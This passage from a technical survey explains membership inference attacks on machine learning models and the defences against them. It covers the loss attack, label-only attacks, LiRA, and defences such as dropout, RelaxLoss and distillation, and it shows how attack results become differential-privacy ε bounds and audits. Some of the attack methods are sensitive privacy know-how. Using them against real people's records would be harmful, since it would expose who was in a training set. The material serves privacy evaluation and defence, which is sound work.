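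A similar attack from Yeom and colleagues uses the model's loss on the record, which is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. If the loss can't exceed some value B, the attacker says "non-member" with probability loss/B. TPR is then 1 minus the average loss on training records divided by B, and FPR is the same expression for new records. Subtracting gives

advantage = (average loss on new records − average loss on training records)/B.

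If the loss is 0 for a correct classification and 1 for a wrong one, the attack reduces to guessing "member" whenever the model is right, and its advantage equals the gap between training and test accuracy. Later researchers mostly use a plain threshold on the loss instead.

For a model that predicts a number, the attacker can use the standard errors that developers often publish. If the errors follow a bell curve and are typically twice as large on new records as on training records, Yeom and colleagues' formula gives the attacker an advantage of 0.32. The attacker guesses "member" when the error is small enough, which correctly identifies 83% of members but wrongly labels 50% of non-members as members.

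The loss attack needs the record's true label, which Salem and colleagues point out can be hard to get in biomedical settings. But the label helps when the model confidently puts a record in the wrong class. The loss attack then counts the error as evidence that the record was not in the training data, while an attacker who looks only at the highest probability would call the record a member.

### Attacks that see only the predicted label

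A service can block most of these attacks by returning only the predicted class. An attacker who knows the true label can still guess "member" when the prediction is right. To do better, the attacker has to estimate the model's confidence from labels alone.

An attacker who sees only the predicted label can measure how much a record must change before the label changes. In a logistic regression, confidence rises with the record's distance from the decision boundary, so the distance gives the same information as the confidence. Neural networks behave similarly enough for this to work. The 2020 paper *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* used this measure and confirmed that members typically lie further from the boundary than non-members.

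Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, turned this into an attack.

1. The attacker starts from a random input that the model puts in a different class from the record.
2. The attacker moves this input along the decision boundary towards the record, looking only at the labels, until it is as close as possible.
3. The remaining distance is the record's score. A record that the model already misclassifies scores zero.
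4. The attacker says "member" if the score exceeds a threshold.

On a CIFAR-100 model with 30,000 training photographs, guessing "member" whenever the model classified a photograph correctly was 83.5% accurate. The distance attack was 88.0% accurate, and an attack that used all the model's output probabilities was 88.1% accurate. The distance attack needed about 2,500 queries per record, which would cost about 25 cents at a commercial service's prices. A cheaper version, which checks whether the model still classifies the photograph correctly after a small shift or rotation, was 84.6% accurate.

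A label-only attack uses less of the target's output but can still rely on knowledge of the target. Choquette-Choo and colleagues, for example, tuned the threshold on a shadow model with the target's architecture and similar data. Their attacks get around defences that change only the probabilities, but the accuracies above don't show whether they can identify any member with confidence. *OSLO* (2024) reports that label-only attacks typically need many queries and struggle to reach a high TPR at a low FPR. One reason, according to *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023), is that members and non-members often lie at similar distances from the boundary.

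### LiRA: a separate test for each record

The same problem affects every attack that applies one threshold to all records. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested the loss attack on a CIFAR-10 model with 92% test accuracy. The attack was right 60% of the time, but at an FPR of 0.1% it identified no members. Among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where the attacker should be most certain, only 48% were members. Many of the others were easy photographs that the model would classify confidently whether or not it had trained on them.

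Their likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, therefore asks whether the model's confidence is surprising for this particular record.

1. The attacker trains many shadow models, usually 256, on random halves of a dataset that includes the record. About half of the models then train on the record and half don't.
2. The attacker notes the probability p that each shadow model gives to the record's true class and converts it to a score, log(p/(1 − p)). These scores roughly follow a bell curve, which the probabilities themselves don't.
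3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores from models trained on the record and another to the scores from the rest.
4. The attacker computes the target's score for the record and divides its likelihood under the "in" curve by its likelihood under the "out" curve. A high ratio means "member".

Suppose the target model gives two photographs of ships the same score of 5, which corresponds to a confidence of 99.3%. One ship is unusual, and the shadow models' scores for its photograph average 6 when they trained on it and 2 when they didn't. The other ship is ordinary, and the averages are 5.5 and 5. If the scores in all four cases are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a score of 5 is about 55 times as likely for a member as for a non-member with the unusual ship, and slightly less likely for a member than for a non-member with the ordinary one. The loss attack would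 treat the two photographs identically.

In statistical theory, the best test at any given FPR compares how likely the whole model is with and without the record in the training data. Nobody can compute that for a neural network, so LiRA compares how likely a single number computed from the model is in each case. Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier attacks.

| Attack | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
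|---|---|---|---|
| Loss attack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% |
| Shokri and colleagues' shadow models | 0.3% | 1.6% | 59.6% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% |

The three attacks have similar accuracy, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would miss most of the difference.

Salem and colleagues found that going from one shadow model to ten made little difference, whereas LiRA gets much weaker with fewer than 64. This is because Salem's attack uses shadow models only to learn one general rule, while LiRA has to estimate two bell curves for every record. Work reviewed by Jebreel and colleagues reports that LiRA is close to random guessing with two shadow models. The compute needed was modest in Carlini and colleagues' experiments, where a CIFAR model took six minutes to train and 256 of them would take about 26 hours on one machine, but it would be prohibitive for a large language model.

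The "offline" version needs less computation. The attacker trains shadow models in advance on data that excludes the record, then tests only whether the target's score is unusually high for a non-member. With the same number of shadow models, its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was at most 20% lower than the full attack's.

LiRA's attacker doesn't need to know the target's exact architecture. When Carlini and colleagues attacked a ResNet-34, a standard image network, using smaller or larger shadow models from the same family, TPR fell only from 5% to 4%. Shadow data from a different source also reduced TPR, but similar data worked equally well whether or not it overlapped with the target's training set.

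### Fewer shadow models, or none

Several later attacks keep a separate test for each record but need less computation. RMIA, which Jebreel and colleagues also review, does about as well as LiRA with one to four shadow models. In *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a small number of models to imitate the target and report better results than earlier attacks with under 5% of the computation. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) uses one small model, trained to predict, for each record, the score that only a chosen share of non-members would exceed.

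Other attacks train no models. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that makes slightly altered copies of a text and checks whether the target model assigns the original a higher probability than the copies. The attack takes about 101 runs of the model per text.

*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) applies the same idea to images. It follows the offline version of LiRA but replaces the shadow models' scores for the record with the target's own scores for similar images, called neighbours. The neighbours are test photographs of the same class or variations of the record produced by an image generator. If a neighbour is too similar to the record, the target's memory of the record raises the neighbour's score too. If it is too different, its score gives little information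 about the record. The researchers have no way to find the right distance for each record in advance.

In the strongest version, the attacker computes the neighbours' scores on a snapshot of the target model from early in training, before the model has memorised much. The table gives TPR at an FPR of 0.1% on CIFAR-10. The baseline is an earlier attack that also uses only the target but doesn't adjust for each record, and RelaxLoss is an empirical defence.

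| Target model | Baseline | Neighbours, with early snapshots | LiRA (offline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 23.4% | 85.0% | 97.0% |
| RelaxLoss | 1.1% | 21.5% | 69.2% |
| DP-SGD | 0.7% | 2.5% | 12.2% |

These rates are far higher than the 8.4% that Carlini and colleagues measured because the test records were deliberately mislabelled canaries, which a model can fit only by memorising them. The neighbour attack comes close to LiRA on the undefended model, but LiRA identifies about three times as many canaries under RelaxLoss and five times as many under DP-SGD. Testing with the neighbour attack alone would therefore underestimate leakage most on the defended models.

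The figures also favour the neighbour attack because Rita and colleagues report the best result over many settings of the image generator and use snapshots from training, which outsiders don't usually have. Without snapshots, the version that uses test photographs fell from 99.0% to 74.9% on undefended CIFAR-100 models, although the version with generated images reached almost 96%.

*ImpMIA* needs the target's weights instead. Theory suggests that when a network learns to classify its training data perfectly, its weights approach a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training example near the decision boundary. Each gradient shows how the weights would have to change to separate that example more clearly from the closest wrong class. An attacker can compute the gradients for a pool of candidate records and look for the coefficients that best reproduce the weights. Records with large coefficients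 are probably members.

The pool has to contain at least part of the training set, which is a much stronger requirement than having one patient's file. This suits someone who suspects that a developer trained on part of a known dataset. But the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the training procedure. The comparison with LiRA on CINIC-10, a larger collection of photographs in CIFAR-10's ten classes, shows how much LiRA relies on such knowledge.

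| What LiRA's attacker doesn't know | LiRA, TPR at 0.01% FPR | *ImpMIA*, TPR at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing missing | 7.6% | 3.7% |
| Training settings | 5.8% | 3.7% |
| Which candidates come from the training distribution | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| Share of members in the pool | 5.7% | 5.2% |
| All three | 2.3% | 5.3% |

LiRA outperforms the other attack when its attacker lacks any one of these three pieces of knowledge, and does worse only when all three are missing. Both attacks miss more than 90% of members in every row.

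### Estimating a model's vulnerability from its losses

A developer can estimate how exposed a model is without attacking individual records. In *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025) predict LiRA's TPR from the model's losses on its training and test sets.

In image classifiers, a small share of test photographs have a very high loss because they are unusual. The training set should contain a similar share of unusual photographs, but few of them have a high loss, because the model has memorised them. LiRA can identify these memorised records. The developer finds the loss that only 0.1% of training records exceed and calculates the share of test records above it. A larger share implies that the model has memorised more.

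Across ten architectures and four datasets, a straight line through these shares predicted LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. The error was 4.6 points when predicting from RMIA with two shadow models, and 8.6 points when predicting from the gap between training and test accuracy. The line's error rose to 6.4 points on datasets not used to fit it.

The same method fails for language models, whose training and test losses are almost identical. Dodd and colleagues suggest that the model learns much of the same information from a text's near-duplicates elsewhere in the training data. For five GPT-2 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, the AUC of the simple loss attack predicted LiRA's TPR with an error of 1.8 points. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) also finds that an easily computed statistic,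 the ratio of test loss to training loss, closely tracks LiRA's success.

Such estimates are useful for comparing many versions of a model during development, but they don't show which people are exposed or reveal leakage that LiRA misses. An error of a few points is also large for a well-defended model on which LiRA itself identifies only a few percent of members.

### What each attacker must know

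| Attacker | Access to the target | True label | Data | Knowledge of the target's training | Models to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shokri and colleagues | Probabilities | Yes | Similar to the training data | Same method or same commercial service | Many shadow models, one attack model per class |
| Salem and colleagues, one shadow model | Probabilities | No | Similar to the training data | None, if the pool includes the target's type | One shadow model, or one per type, and one attack model |
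| Salem and colleagues, unrelated data | Probabilities | No | Any labelled dataset | None | One shadow model and one attack model |
| Salem and colleagues, no training | Probabilities | No | Random inputs | None | None |
| Loss attack (Yeom and colleagues) | Loss on the record | Yes | None | Largest possible loss, or typical errors | None |
| Boundary distance (Choquette-Choo and colleagues) | Predicted label, about 2,500 queries | Yes | Similar to the training data | Architecture | One shadow model to set the threshold |
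| LiRA (Carlini and colleagues) | Probabilities | Yes | Similar to the training data | Approximate architecture and settings | 64 to 256 shadow models |
| Neighbours (Rita and colleagues) | Probabilities, plus early snapshots for the best version | Yes | Similar non-members or an image generator | None | None |
| *ImpMIA* | Weights | Yes | A pool containing part of the training set | None | None |
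| Developer's estimate (Dodd and colleagues) | Losses | Yes | The full training and test sets | None | None, once someone has fitted the line to LiRA results |

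## Defences that keep the model accurate

Every attack so far relies on some difference between a model's behaviour on its training records and on new ones. A developer who doesn't want to lose accuracy to DP-SGD's noise can try to shrink that difference or hide it. Shrinking it usually starts with reducing overfitting, which often makes the model more accurate as well. But a model can leak without overfitting, and each defence built specifically against membership inference removes one signal and leaves others.

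### Why less overfitting helps

The loss attack from Yeom and colleagues has an advantage equal to the model's generalisation error (the gap between its average loss on new records and on training records) divided by the largest possible loss. If the loss only counts right and wrong answers, a classifier that gets 100% of its training records right and 80% of new ones gives the attacker an advantage of 0.20. (Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, has no maximum, so the version with accuracies is the easy one to apply.)

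The equality holds for one simple attack, and the best attacker does at least as well. No defence can therefore push the best attacker's advantage below the gap between training and test accuracy, and a paper that reports a lower advantage has used a weak attack. The theorem gives no upper bound, so closing the gap defeats the simple attack but guarantees nothing about others. However, *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that the accuracy of most attacks rises with the gap.

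### A leak that leaves no gap

A theorem shows that a model can generalise well and still reveal almost perfectly which records it was trained on. The proof adds a hidden channel to any training algorithm that generalises well. Yeom and colleagues designed a practical version, a leaky training procedure that uses secret keys.

1. The developer draws k secret keys. Each key turns a record into a random-looking input and a random-looking label.
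2. The modified model gives those labels on those inputs for every record in its training set. On all other inputs it behaves like the ordinary model.
3. An attacker with the keys computes the k inputs for a record, queries the model on them, and says "member" if all k labels match.

A member always passes this test, while a non-member passes only by luck, with a probability of 1 in 1,000 for ten classes and three keys. The attacker's advantage is 1 minus this probability, minus the tiny chance that a fresh draw from the population is already in the training set. The generalisation error hardly changes because ordinary records almost never match the secret inputs.

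Yeom and colleagues tested the practical version on convolutional networks, with three artificial examples per record. Once the networks were large enough, the advantage was at least 0.9 on all three image datasets. The attack worked about equally well on handwritten digits, where the gap between training and test accuracy was under 2 points, and on CIFAR-100, where it was over 80 points. Test accuracy fell by 1.4 to 4.7 points.

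This requires a dishonest developer or a tampered software library, so it isn't evidence that ordinary models with small gaps leak on this scale. But it does show that a small gap doesn't guarantee low leakage.

### Dropout and stacking

Salem and colleagues proposed two defences against their own attacks, both aimed at overfitting. The first is dropout, a standard technique that deletes a random share of a network's connections at each training step. They deleted half of the connections in the input and hidden layers, and they let the attacker know this and train the shadow model the same way.

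On CIFAR-100, dropout reduced the precision of the attack with one shadow model from 0.95 to 0.61 and its true positive rate (TPR) from 0.95 to 0.60. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack's advantage fell from 0.90 to about 0.22. The target's test accuracy went from 22% to 21%. On shopping records with 100 classes, precision fell from 0.89 to 0.64 and TPR from 0.86 to 0.63. Dropout made the target more accurate on more than half of the datasets, for instance raising its accuracy from 72% to 83% on shopping records with 50 classes. Deleting three quarters of the connections lowered both precision and TPR to 0.53 on the 100-class shopping records, but also made the target less accurate.

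Dropout works only on neural networks, so Salem and colleagues proposed stacking for other classifiers. The developer splits the training data into three separate parts. A neural network trains on the first part and a random forest on the second. A logistic regression trained on the third part combines their outputs into the final answer. Each record then directly influences only one of the three models. On CIFAR-10, stacking cut the precision and TPR of the shadow-model attack by more than 30%. But each model has less data to learn from, and on several datasets, including the shopping records, stacking reduced accuracy more than dropout did.

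Neither dropout nor stacking worked everywhere. Dropout barely protected the classifier of newsgroup posts, while stacking cut the attack's precision and TPR on that classifier by 28%. Against the attacker who trains no models and only applies a threshold to the highest probability, dropout raised the attack's TPR on handwritten digits.

An advantage of 0.22 is still large, and it doesn't by itself imply any particular ε. The evaluation used average precision and TPR, which may not reveal that an attacker can identify a few records with confidence. Salem and colleagues didn't compare either defence with a differentially private model, so their results don't show whether a little noise would have protected members better at the same accuracy.

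### Other ways to reduce overfitting

Later tests of standard techniques show that this approach works unevenly. In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with simple thresholds on the loss and on prediction uncertainty. The table shows the highest advantage that any threshold gave.

| Training technique | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | Advantage |
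|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 87.91% | 12.1 | 0.22 |
| Early stopping | 99.97% | 87.93% | 12.0 | 0.22 |
| Mild penalty on large weights | 99.99% | 91.46% | 8.5 | 0.19 |
| Mild penalty and 25% dropout | 99.85% | 91.78% | 8.1 | 0.15 |
| Mild penalty and 50% dropout | 91.97% | 84.89% | 7.1 | 0.08 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 60.35% | 59.71% | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Label smoothing | 99.99% | 86.47% | 13.5 | 0.37 |

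A mild penalty with some dropout improved both accuracy and privacy, but lowering the membership advantage below 0.1 made the model less accurate than the undefended one.

Label smoothing, which developers use to prevent overconfidence, trains the model towards softened targets, such as 90% for the right class with the rest shared among the others. It widened the accuracy gap by little more than a point but raised the advantage from 0.22 to 0.37. On shopping records, it improved test accuracy from 87.5% to 88.5%, but the advantage still rose from 0.14 to 0.16. Khalil and colleagues suggest that it leaves a recognisable pattern in the model's predictions on its training records.

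Data augmentation, which trains the model on randomly altered copies of each image, has given much better results. Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, attacked image classifiers with LiRA. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA identified 19.6% of members without augmentation, 0.73% when training used random crops, and 0.18% when it combined every technique they tried. Test accuracy rose from 76.6% without augmentation to 89.2% with all the techniques combined.

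The lowest of these figures may make the defence look stronger than it is. When the attacker also trained the shadow models with all the techniques combined, the attack became less successful. An attacker could do better by ignoring what they knew about the training, so this wasn't the strongest attack available. When the model was trained with a single augmentation method, using the same method for the shadow models made the attack up to five times as successful.

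They also attacked more than 1,000 models with the same architecture and training data. The accuracy gap predicted LiRA's success better than test accuracy did, but LiRA identified up to ten times as many members in some models as in others with the same gap.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) built an attacker into training in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, whereas general techniques against overfitting aren't designed with attackers in mind. The model and the attacker are two networks that learn in alternation.

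1. The attack network sees records with their labels and the classifier's predictions on them. Half come from the training set and half from a separate reference set, and the network learns to tell the two apart.
2. The classifier then updates its weights to reduce its classification loss plus λ times the attacker's success. A larger λ gives more weight to privacy.

The developer has to set the reference records aside, which is a drawback when data are scarce. For a model trained on 20,000 shopping records, attack accuracy was 59.2% with 1,000 reference records and 51.6% with 20,000.

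In theory, if both networks are flexible enough and training finds the optimum, this process makes predictions on members indistinguishable from predictions on non-members. The reported accuracies show that this didn't happen. The last column below gives the accuracy of an attacker who guesses "member" whenever the model's prediction is right, calculated from the accuracy gap using Yeom's theorem.

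| Dataset and model | Test accuracy without and with defence | Gap with defence (points) | Reported attack accuracy | Accuracy of the simple guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 80.1%, 76.5% | 15.7 | 51.6% | 58% |
| Hospital stays | 51.9%, 47.5% | 7.5 | 51.0% | 54% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 44.7%, 43.6% | 22.7 | 50.7% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 70.6%, 67.6% | 12.7 | 51.0% | 56% |

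In every row, an attack that needs no training beats the neural network that Nasr and colleagues used for their evaluation. The defence did reduce the gap, more than halving it in three of the four cases, so it helps somewhat to prevent overfitting. Beyond that, it removes only the patterns that its own simulated attacker can find.

### Holding the loss above a floor

If an attacker can identify members by their low loss, a developer can stop the loss from getting too low. *RelaxLoss* (Chen, Yu and Fritz, 2022) sets a target α for the average loss of a training batch. Training proceeds normally while the average is above α. When it falls below α, the algorithm alternates between two other procedures from one pass through the data to the next.

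- **It raises the loss.** The algorithm moves the weights in the direction that makes the model fit the batch less well. Records with a high loss tend to move furthest, so this also spreads the training losses out.
- **It flattens the wrong answers.** The algorithm keeps the probability of the correct class and trains the model to share the remainder equally among the other classes. No single wrong class then overtakes the right one easily, which protects accuracy.

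On CIFAR-10, the AUC of a loss-threshold attack was 0.84 with normal training, 0.67 with α = 0.5 and 0.57 with α = 1. At settings chosen to preserve accuracy, the defended models were at least as accurate as the undefended ones, and 3.3 points more accurate in one CIFAR-10 case.

Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the defence and its settings. The best attack without that knowledge did no better than guessing on nearly every model. When attackers had it, accuracy rose to between 54% and 58% on five of the seven models, 68% on another and 84% on a CIFAR-100 network. An accuracy of 84% corresponds to a membership advantage of 0.68.

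RelaxLoss removes the difference in average loss between members and non-members. But α applies to the batch as a whole, so one unusual record can still have a much lower loss than it would if the model had never seen it. A test that judges each record separately, such as LiRA, can detect this. Chen and colleagues also justified the method with the theory that an optimal attack needs only the loss, but Suri and colleagues have since shown that this theory doesn't hold for ordinary SGD.

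### Masking the confidences

Some defences leave the trained model unchanged and alter its output. *MemGuard* (2019) adds noise to the probabilities the model returns. It first searches for a noise vector that would make an attack classifier err, subject to limits on how much the probabilities may change. It then adds that noise with a certain probability, which keeps the average distortion within a set budget.

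*MemGuard*'s noise has to mislead the attacker's classifier, but the defender can only guess what that classifier looks like. Chen and colleagues found that *MemGuard* and adversarial regularisation both worked against a neural-network attack but hardly at all against others, such as thresholds on the loss. *MemGuard* also gives no protection once an attacker has the weights, because the noise is added only to the model's outputs.

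*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes HAMP as a defence that discourages confident predictions during training, partly through label smoothing, and randomly replaces the probabilities at prediction time, keeping only the order of the classes. The exact numbers are then uninformative, so attacks that threshold a confidence get no useful information from them.

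The predicted label survives both defences, since a service that changed it would be less accurate. Label-only attacks therefore still work.

Khalil and colleagues proposed a more selective mask. When a record lies far from the centre of its predicted class, the mask blends the model's raw scores with those of the class centre, so that unusual records get answers like those of typical ones. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the advantage from 0.22 to 0.12 for the otherwise undefended model, and from 0.15 to 0.08 for the model with a mild penalty and 25% dropout, with no loss of accuracy. The test used only attacks that read the scores the mask changes, so it is weak evidence of protection against attackers who use labels or weights.

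### Distillation

Distillation trains a second model, the student, to imitate the answers of a first model, the teacher. The developer releases only the student. As a defence, distillation is meant to keep the student from learning from any answer that a teacher has memorised.

SELENA does this with several teachers. As Aerni and colleagues describe it, the developer divides the training data into partly overlapping chunks and trains one teacher on each. The student then learns from the whole training set, but its target for each record is the average prediction of the teachers that did not train on that record. This removes the most direct signal of membership, because those teachers' predictions for the record are like their predictions for any other record they were not trained on.

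The file can still affect the student through the teachers that trained on it. They supply the targets for other records, including similar ones, and those targets may carry traces of the file. The student also still trains on the file itself, but with a different label.

In distillation with synthetic data, the student sees no real records at all.

1. The developer trains a teacher on the private data in the normal way.
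2. A generator learns to produce artificial images that make the teacher's internal statistics look as they did on the real data.
3. The student learns from these images, with the teacher's probabilities as labels.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the student stops improving.

In distillation, the student doesn't train directly on the private data, but information about that data can still reach it through the teacher's probabilities, because the teacher trained on every private record without any protection. Some researchers have offered as evidence of privacy the fact that the synthetic images look little like the private ones, but this doesn't rule out leakage through the labels.

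The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a related method, MIAShield, that does not use a student model. The developer keeps several models trained on different data and, for each query, excludes those that trained on the queried record. The service must therefore be able to recognise the record.

When Aerni and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of HAMP, RelaxLoss, SELENA and synthetic-data distillation, they found much more leakage than earlier evaluations had.

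### Leakage that remains without overfitting

The accuracy gap is an average, so it can be small even when a few records are exposed. Suppose a model has memorised 50 unusual records out of 50,000 and behaves on the rest exactly as it does on new data. Those 50 records can widen the gap by at most 0.1 percentage points, yet an attacker might identify each of them as a training record with near certainty.

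Real models come close to this. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 CIFAR-10 models, each trained on a random half of the data, to measure LiRA's success on each image. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA identified the most exposed image as a member in 99.9% of the models trained on it. The usual evaluation, which pools all images, gave a TPR of about 4%. The most exposed images were mislabelled (people labelled "truck"), ambiguous (a bird on a car) or atypical (an aeroplane without wings).

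Khalil and colleagues looked at which images the attack exposed in their most accurate CIFAR-10 model, which used a mild penalty and 25% dropout. They call this model non-overfitted, although its accuracy was 99.85% on its training data and only 91.78% on new data. The images that the attack identified at an FPR of 1% mostly lay at the edges of their classes, like a cat behind a red net or a tiny bird in a blue sky. The model often based its answer on irrelevant details such as the net.

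Better generalisation may not protect such images. Feldman proved that near-optimal accuracy can require memorisation, so a defence that stops a model from memorising rare cases may also make it less accurate on them.

The same problem affects language models, whose average losses on training text and new text can be almost identical. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) calls a model a "silent failure" if its average gap is small but its gap on its rarest sequences is large. An evaluation based on averages would pass such a model.

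The gap can even be reversed. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) analyses models that do well on new data but worse on their training data. Members can then stand out because their errors are unusually large. An attacker who looks for low losses would do worse than chance, but one who knows about the reversal only has to swap the "member" and "non-member" answers.

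## Turning a measured advantage into a value of ε

The attack on Salem and colleagues' dropout defence had an advantage of about 0.22. That number is hard to judge on its own, so an evaluator can use the generic bound to convert it into an "equivalent ε", the ε at which a differentially private model could leak that much. But this is only the smallest ε that the training procedure could have, and anyone who relies on the defence needs to know the largest.

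### Running the bound backwards

Solving the generic bound for ε gives

ε ≥ ln((1 + A − 2δ)/(1 − A)).

If the training procedure has an (ε, δ) guarantee, its ε must be at least the value computed from the measured advantage, because a smaller ε would rule out an advantage that large.

Salem and colleagues reported precision and TPR rather than advantage. They tested equal numbers of members and non-members, so FPR equals TPR × (1 − precision)/precision. For their CIFAR-100 network, taking δ as negligible, the conversion gives the following.

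| CIFAR-100 network | Precision | TPR | FPR | Advantage | Smallest possible ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 2.9 |
| Dropout | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

These values of ε are for replacing a record. The ε for adding or removing a record can be half as large, so the limits for that version are 1.5 and 0.22.

Erlingsson and colleagues published an earlier conversion, ε ≥ ln((1 − δ)/(1 − A)), in *That which we call private*. This conversion comes from their looser bound and gives only ε ≥ 2.3 for the undefended network.

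Advantage is also a wasteful input, because the two error rates contain more information than their difference. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues use both rates. With FNR for the share of members that the attack misses (1 − TPR), the limit is the larger of

ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR) and ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR).

A cautious attacker who flags 201 of 1,000 members and one of 1,000 non-members has an advantage of 0.20, the same as an attacker who flags 300 members and 100 non-members. That advantage implies only ε ≥ 0.41, but using the two rates directly gives a lower bound on ε of 5.3 for the cautious attacker and 1.1 for the other. An evaluator who publishes only the advantage therefore omits most of the evidence that the cautious attacker found.

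### A floor without a ceiling

If an evaluator read 2.9 as the undefended network's level of privacy, the network would rank with differentially private models whose ε is near 3, a typical choice, even though it was badly overfitted. With dropout, its value of 0.44 would look better than the guarantee of almost any differentially private model in use.

An attack's measured advantage gives only a lower limit on ε, because the attack is one example of what can go wrong. An upper limit requires a proof that covers every possible attack, so it is a mistake to treat the measured value as one. A better attack can raise the lower limit, and a better proof can reduce the upper limit, without any change to the model.

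Erlingsson and colleagues measured both limits for a classifier of shopping records trained with DP-SGD. At one noise level, three methods of adding up the leakage gave ceilings of 37,722, 8,421 and 10. Their attack gave a floor of 0.04 for the same training procedure, so its true ε lies between 0.04 and 10. The floor is low partly because of the conversion. The attack caught 7.8% of members at an FPR of 5%, and the sharper formula gives a floor of 0.44 from those two rates.

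For a model trained with an empirical defence, a measured advantage gives a lower bound on ε but no upper bound. If training involves no randomness, for example, an attacker who knows every other record can retrain the model with and without the disputed one and see which version matches. Unless the two versions are identical, the attacker is always right, and no finite ε describes the procedure. Converting the advantage of a weak attack would still give a modest "equivalent ε", and the less successful the attack, the stronger the defence would appear.

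Negoescu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *Epsilon*, propose an ε score that needs no retraining, for models that a company already runs, including those trained without differential privacy. They compare the model's losses on its training data with its losses on other records, compute the error rates at many thresholds and take the largest ε that any pair of rates implies. In tests on more than 500 models, the score for models trained with DP-SGD was always below their DP-SGD ε, as expected of a lower bound.

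Negoescu and colleagues describe the score as a lower limit for one finished model, not for the procedure that produced it. The score's randomness comes from drawing a record from the training set or the population, whereas the randomness in differential privacy comes from training. A company can use the score to help decide which of its models to retrain with noise first, but not to assure customers that a model is as safe as a differentially private one with the same value of ε.

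### One exposed person in a large dataset

The conversion can also fail when the attack is as strong as possible, because advantage averages over records. Aerni and colleagues show this with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame", which picks one person in advance and outputs 1 if that person's record is in the training data and 0 if it isn't. The output reveals nothing about anyone else.

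An attacker who knows the trick can identify one member with certainty and has to guess about the rest. In an evaluation over a dataset D with |D| records, this gives

TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|D|.

With 50,000 records, the best possible advantage is 0.00002, which converts to an ε of at least 0.00004. But for the chosen person, TPR is 1 and FPR is 0. Differential privacy requires TPR ≤ e^ε·FPR + δ, so at those rates δ must be 1 whatever the value of ε, and δ = 1 guarantees nothing.

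Adding records makes the defence look even better in the evaluation, although the exposed person is no better protected. Using both error rates doesn't fix this. An attacker who labels only the exposed person a member makes no false positives, but a single correct guess could be luck, so it supports only a lower bound on ε close to zero.

Ordinary training can also expose a few records far more than the average suggests, as happened with the unusual CIFAR-10 photographs. To get a meaningful lower bound on ε, an evaluator therefore has to choose a record first and then measure how well an attacker does on it.

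### How an audit works

Researchers call such a measurement an audit and use it mainly to check implementations of differential privacy. A proven ε holds only if the code matches the proof. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) lists wrongly calibrated noise and faulty batch sampling among the errors that can invalidate a proven ε.

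An ordinary attack evaluation trains one or a few models and averages over many records. The classic audit does the reverse.

1. The auditor fixes a dataset and one canary, a record chosen because the model is likely to expose it. A photograph with a wrong label is a common choice.
2. The auditor trains many models on the dataset with the canary and many without it, using fresh noise each time.
3. The auditor computes a score for each model, such as its loss on the canary, and guesses "member" when the score passes a threshold.
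4. The errors give estimates of FPR and FNR. The auditor replaces each with the highest value that chance could plausibly have hidden, and puts these into the formula for ε.
5. If the resulting floor is above the claimed ε, the audit is evidence that the claim is false. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) adds the equivalent test for δ, in which the auditor holds ε fixed and looks for a floor on δ above the claimed value.

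Here TPR and FPR describe one record in one dataset, and the only randomness comes from training and the attack. These are the rates that differential privacy limits. The auditor may choose an unnatural dataset, since the guarantee has to hold for every dataset. According to *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), earlier researchers got lower bounds on ε close to the proven value by comparing models trained on a single record with models trained on none. So for DP-SGD the proven ε is nearly tight in the worst case.

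With natural data and access only to the finished model, floors are much lower. Dorseuil and colleagues repeated an audit of a small network that classifies photographs of clothing. The proven ε was 8, and the best floor was 1.1. An auditor can't tell from such a result alone whether the model leaks less than the proof allows or the attack missed something.

### Sampling error

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues work through an audit with 100 models trained on a record and 100 trained without it. The attacker correctly identifies 65 of the first group and wrongly flags 25 of the second. The raw rates give ε ≥ 0.96, but a standard 90% interval runs from 0.30 to 1.49. Their Bayesian method, which treats the two error rates jointly, narrows the interval to between 0.52 and 1.27. The upper end of either interval is not an upper bound on ε, because the intervals account only for sampling error in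 this attack's results, and a better attack could give a higher estimate.

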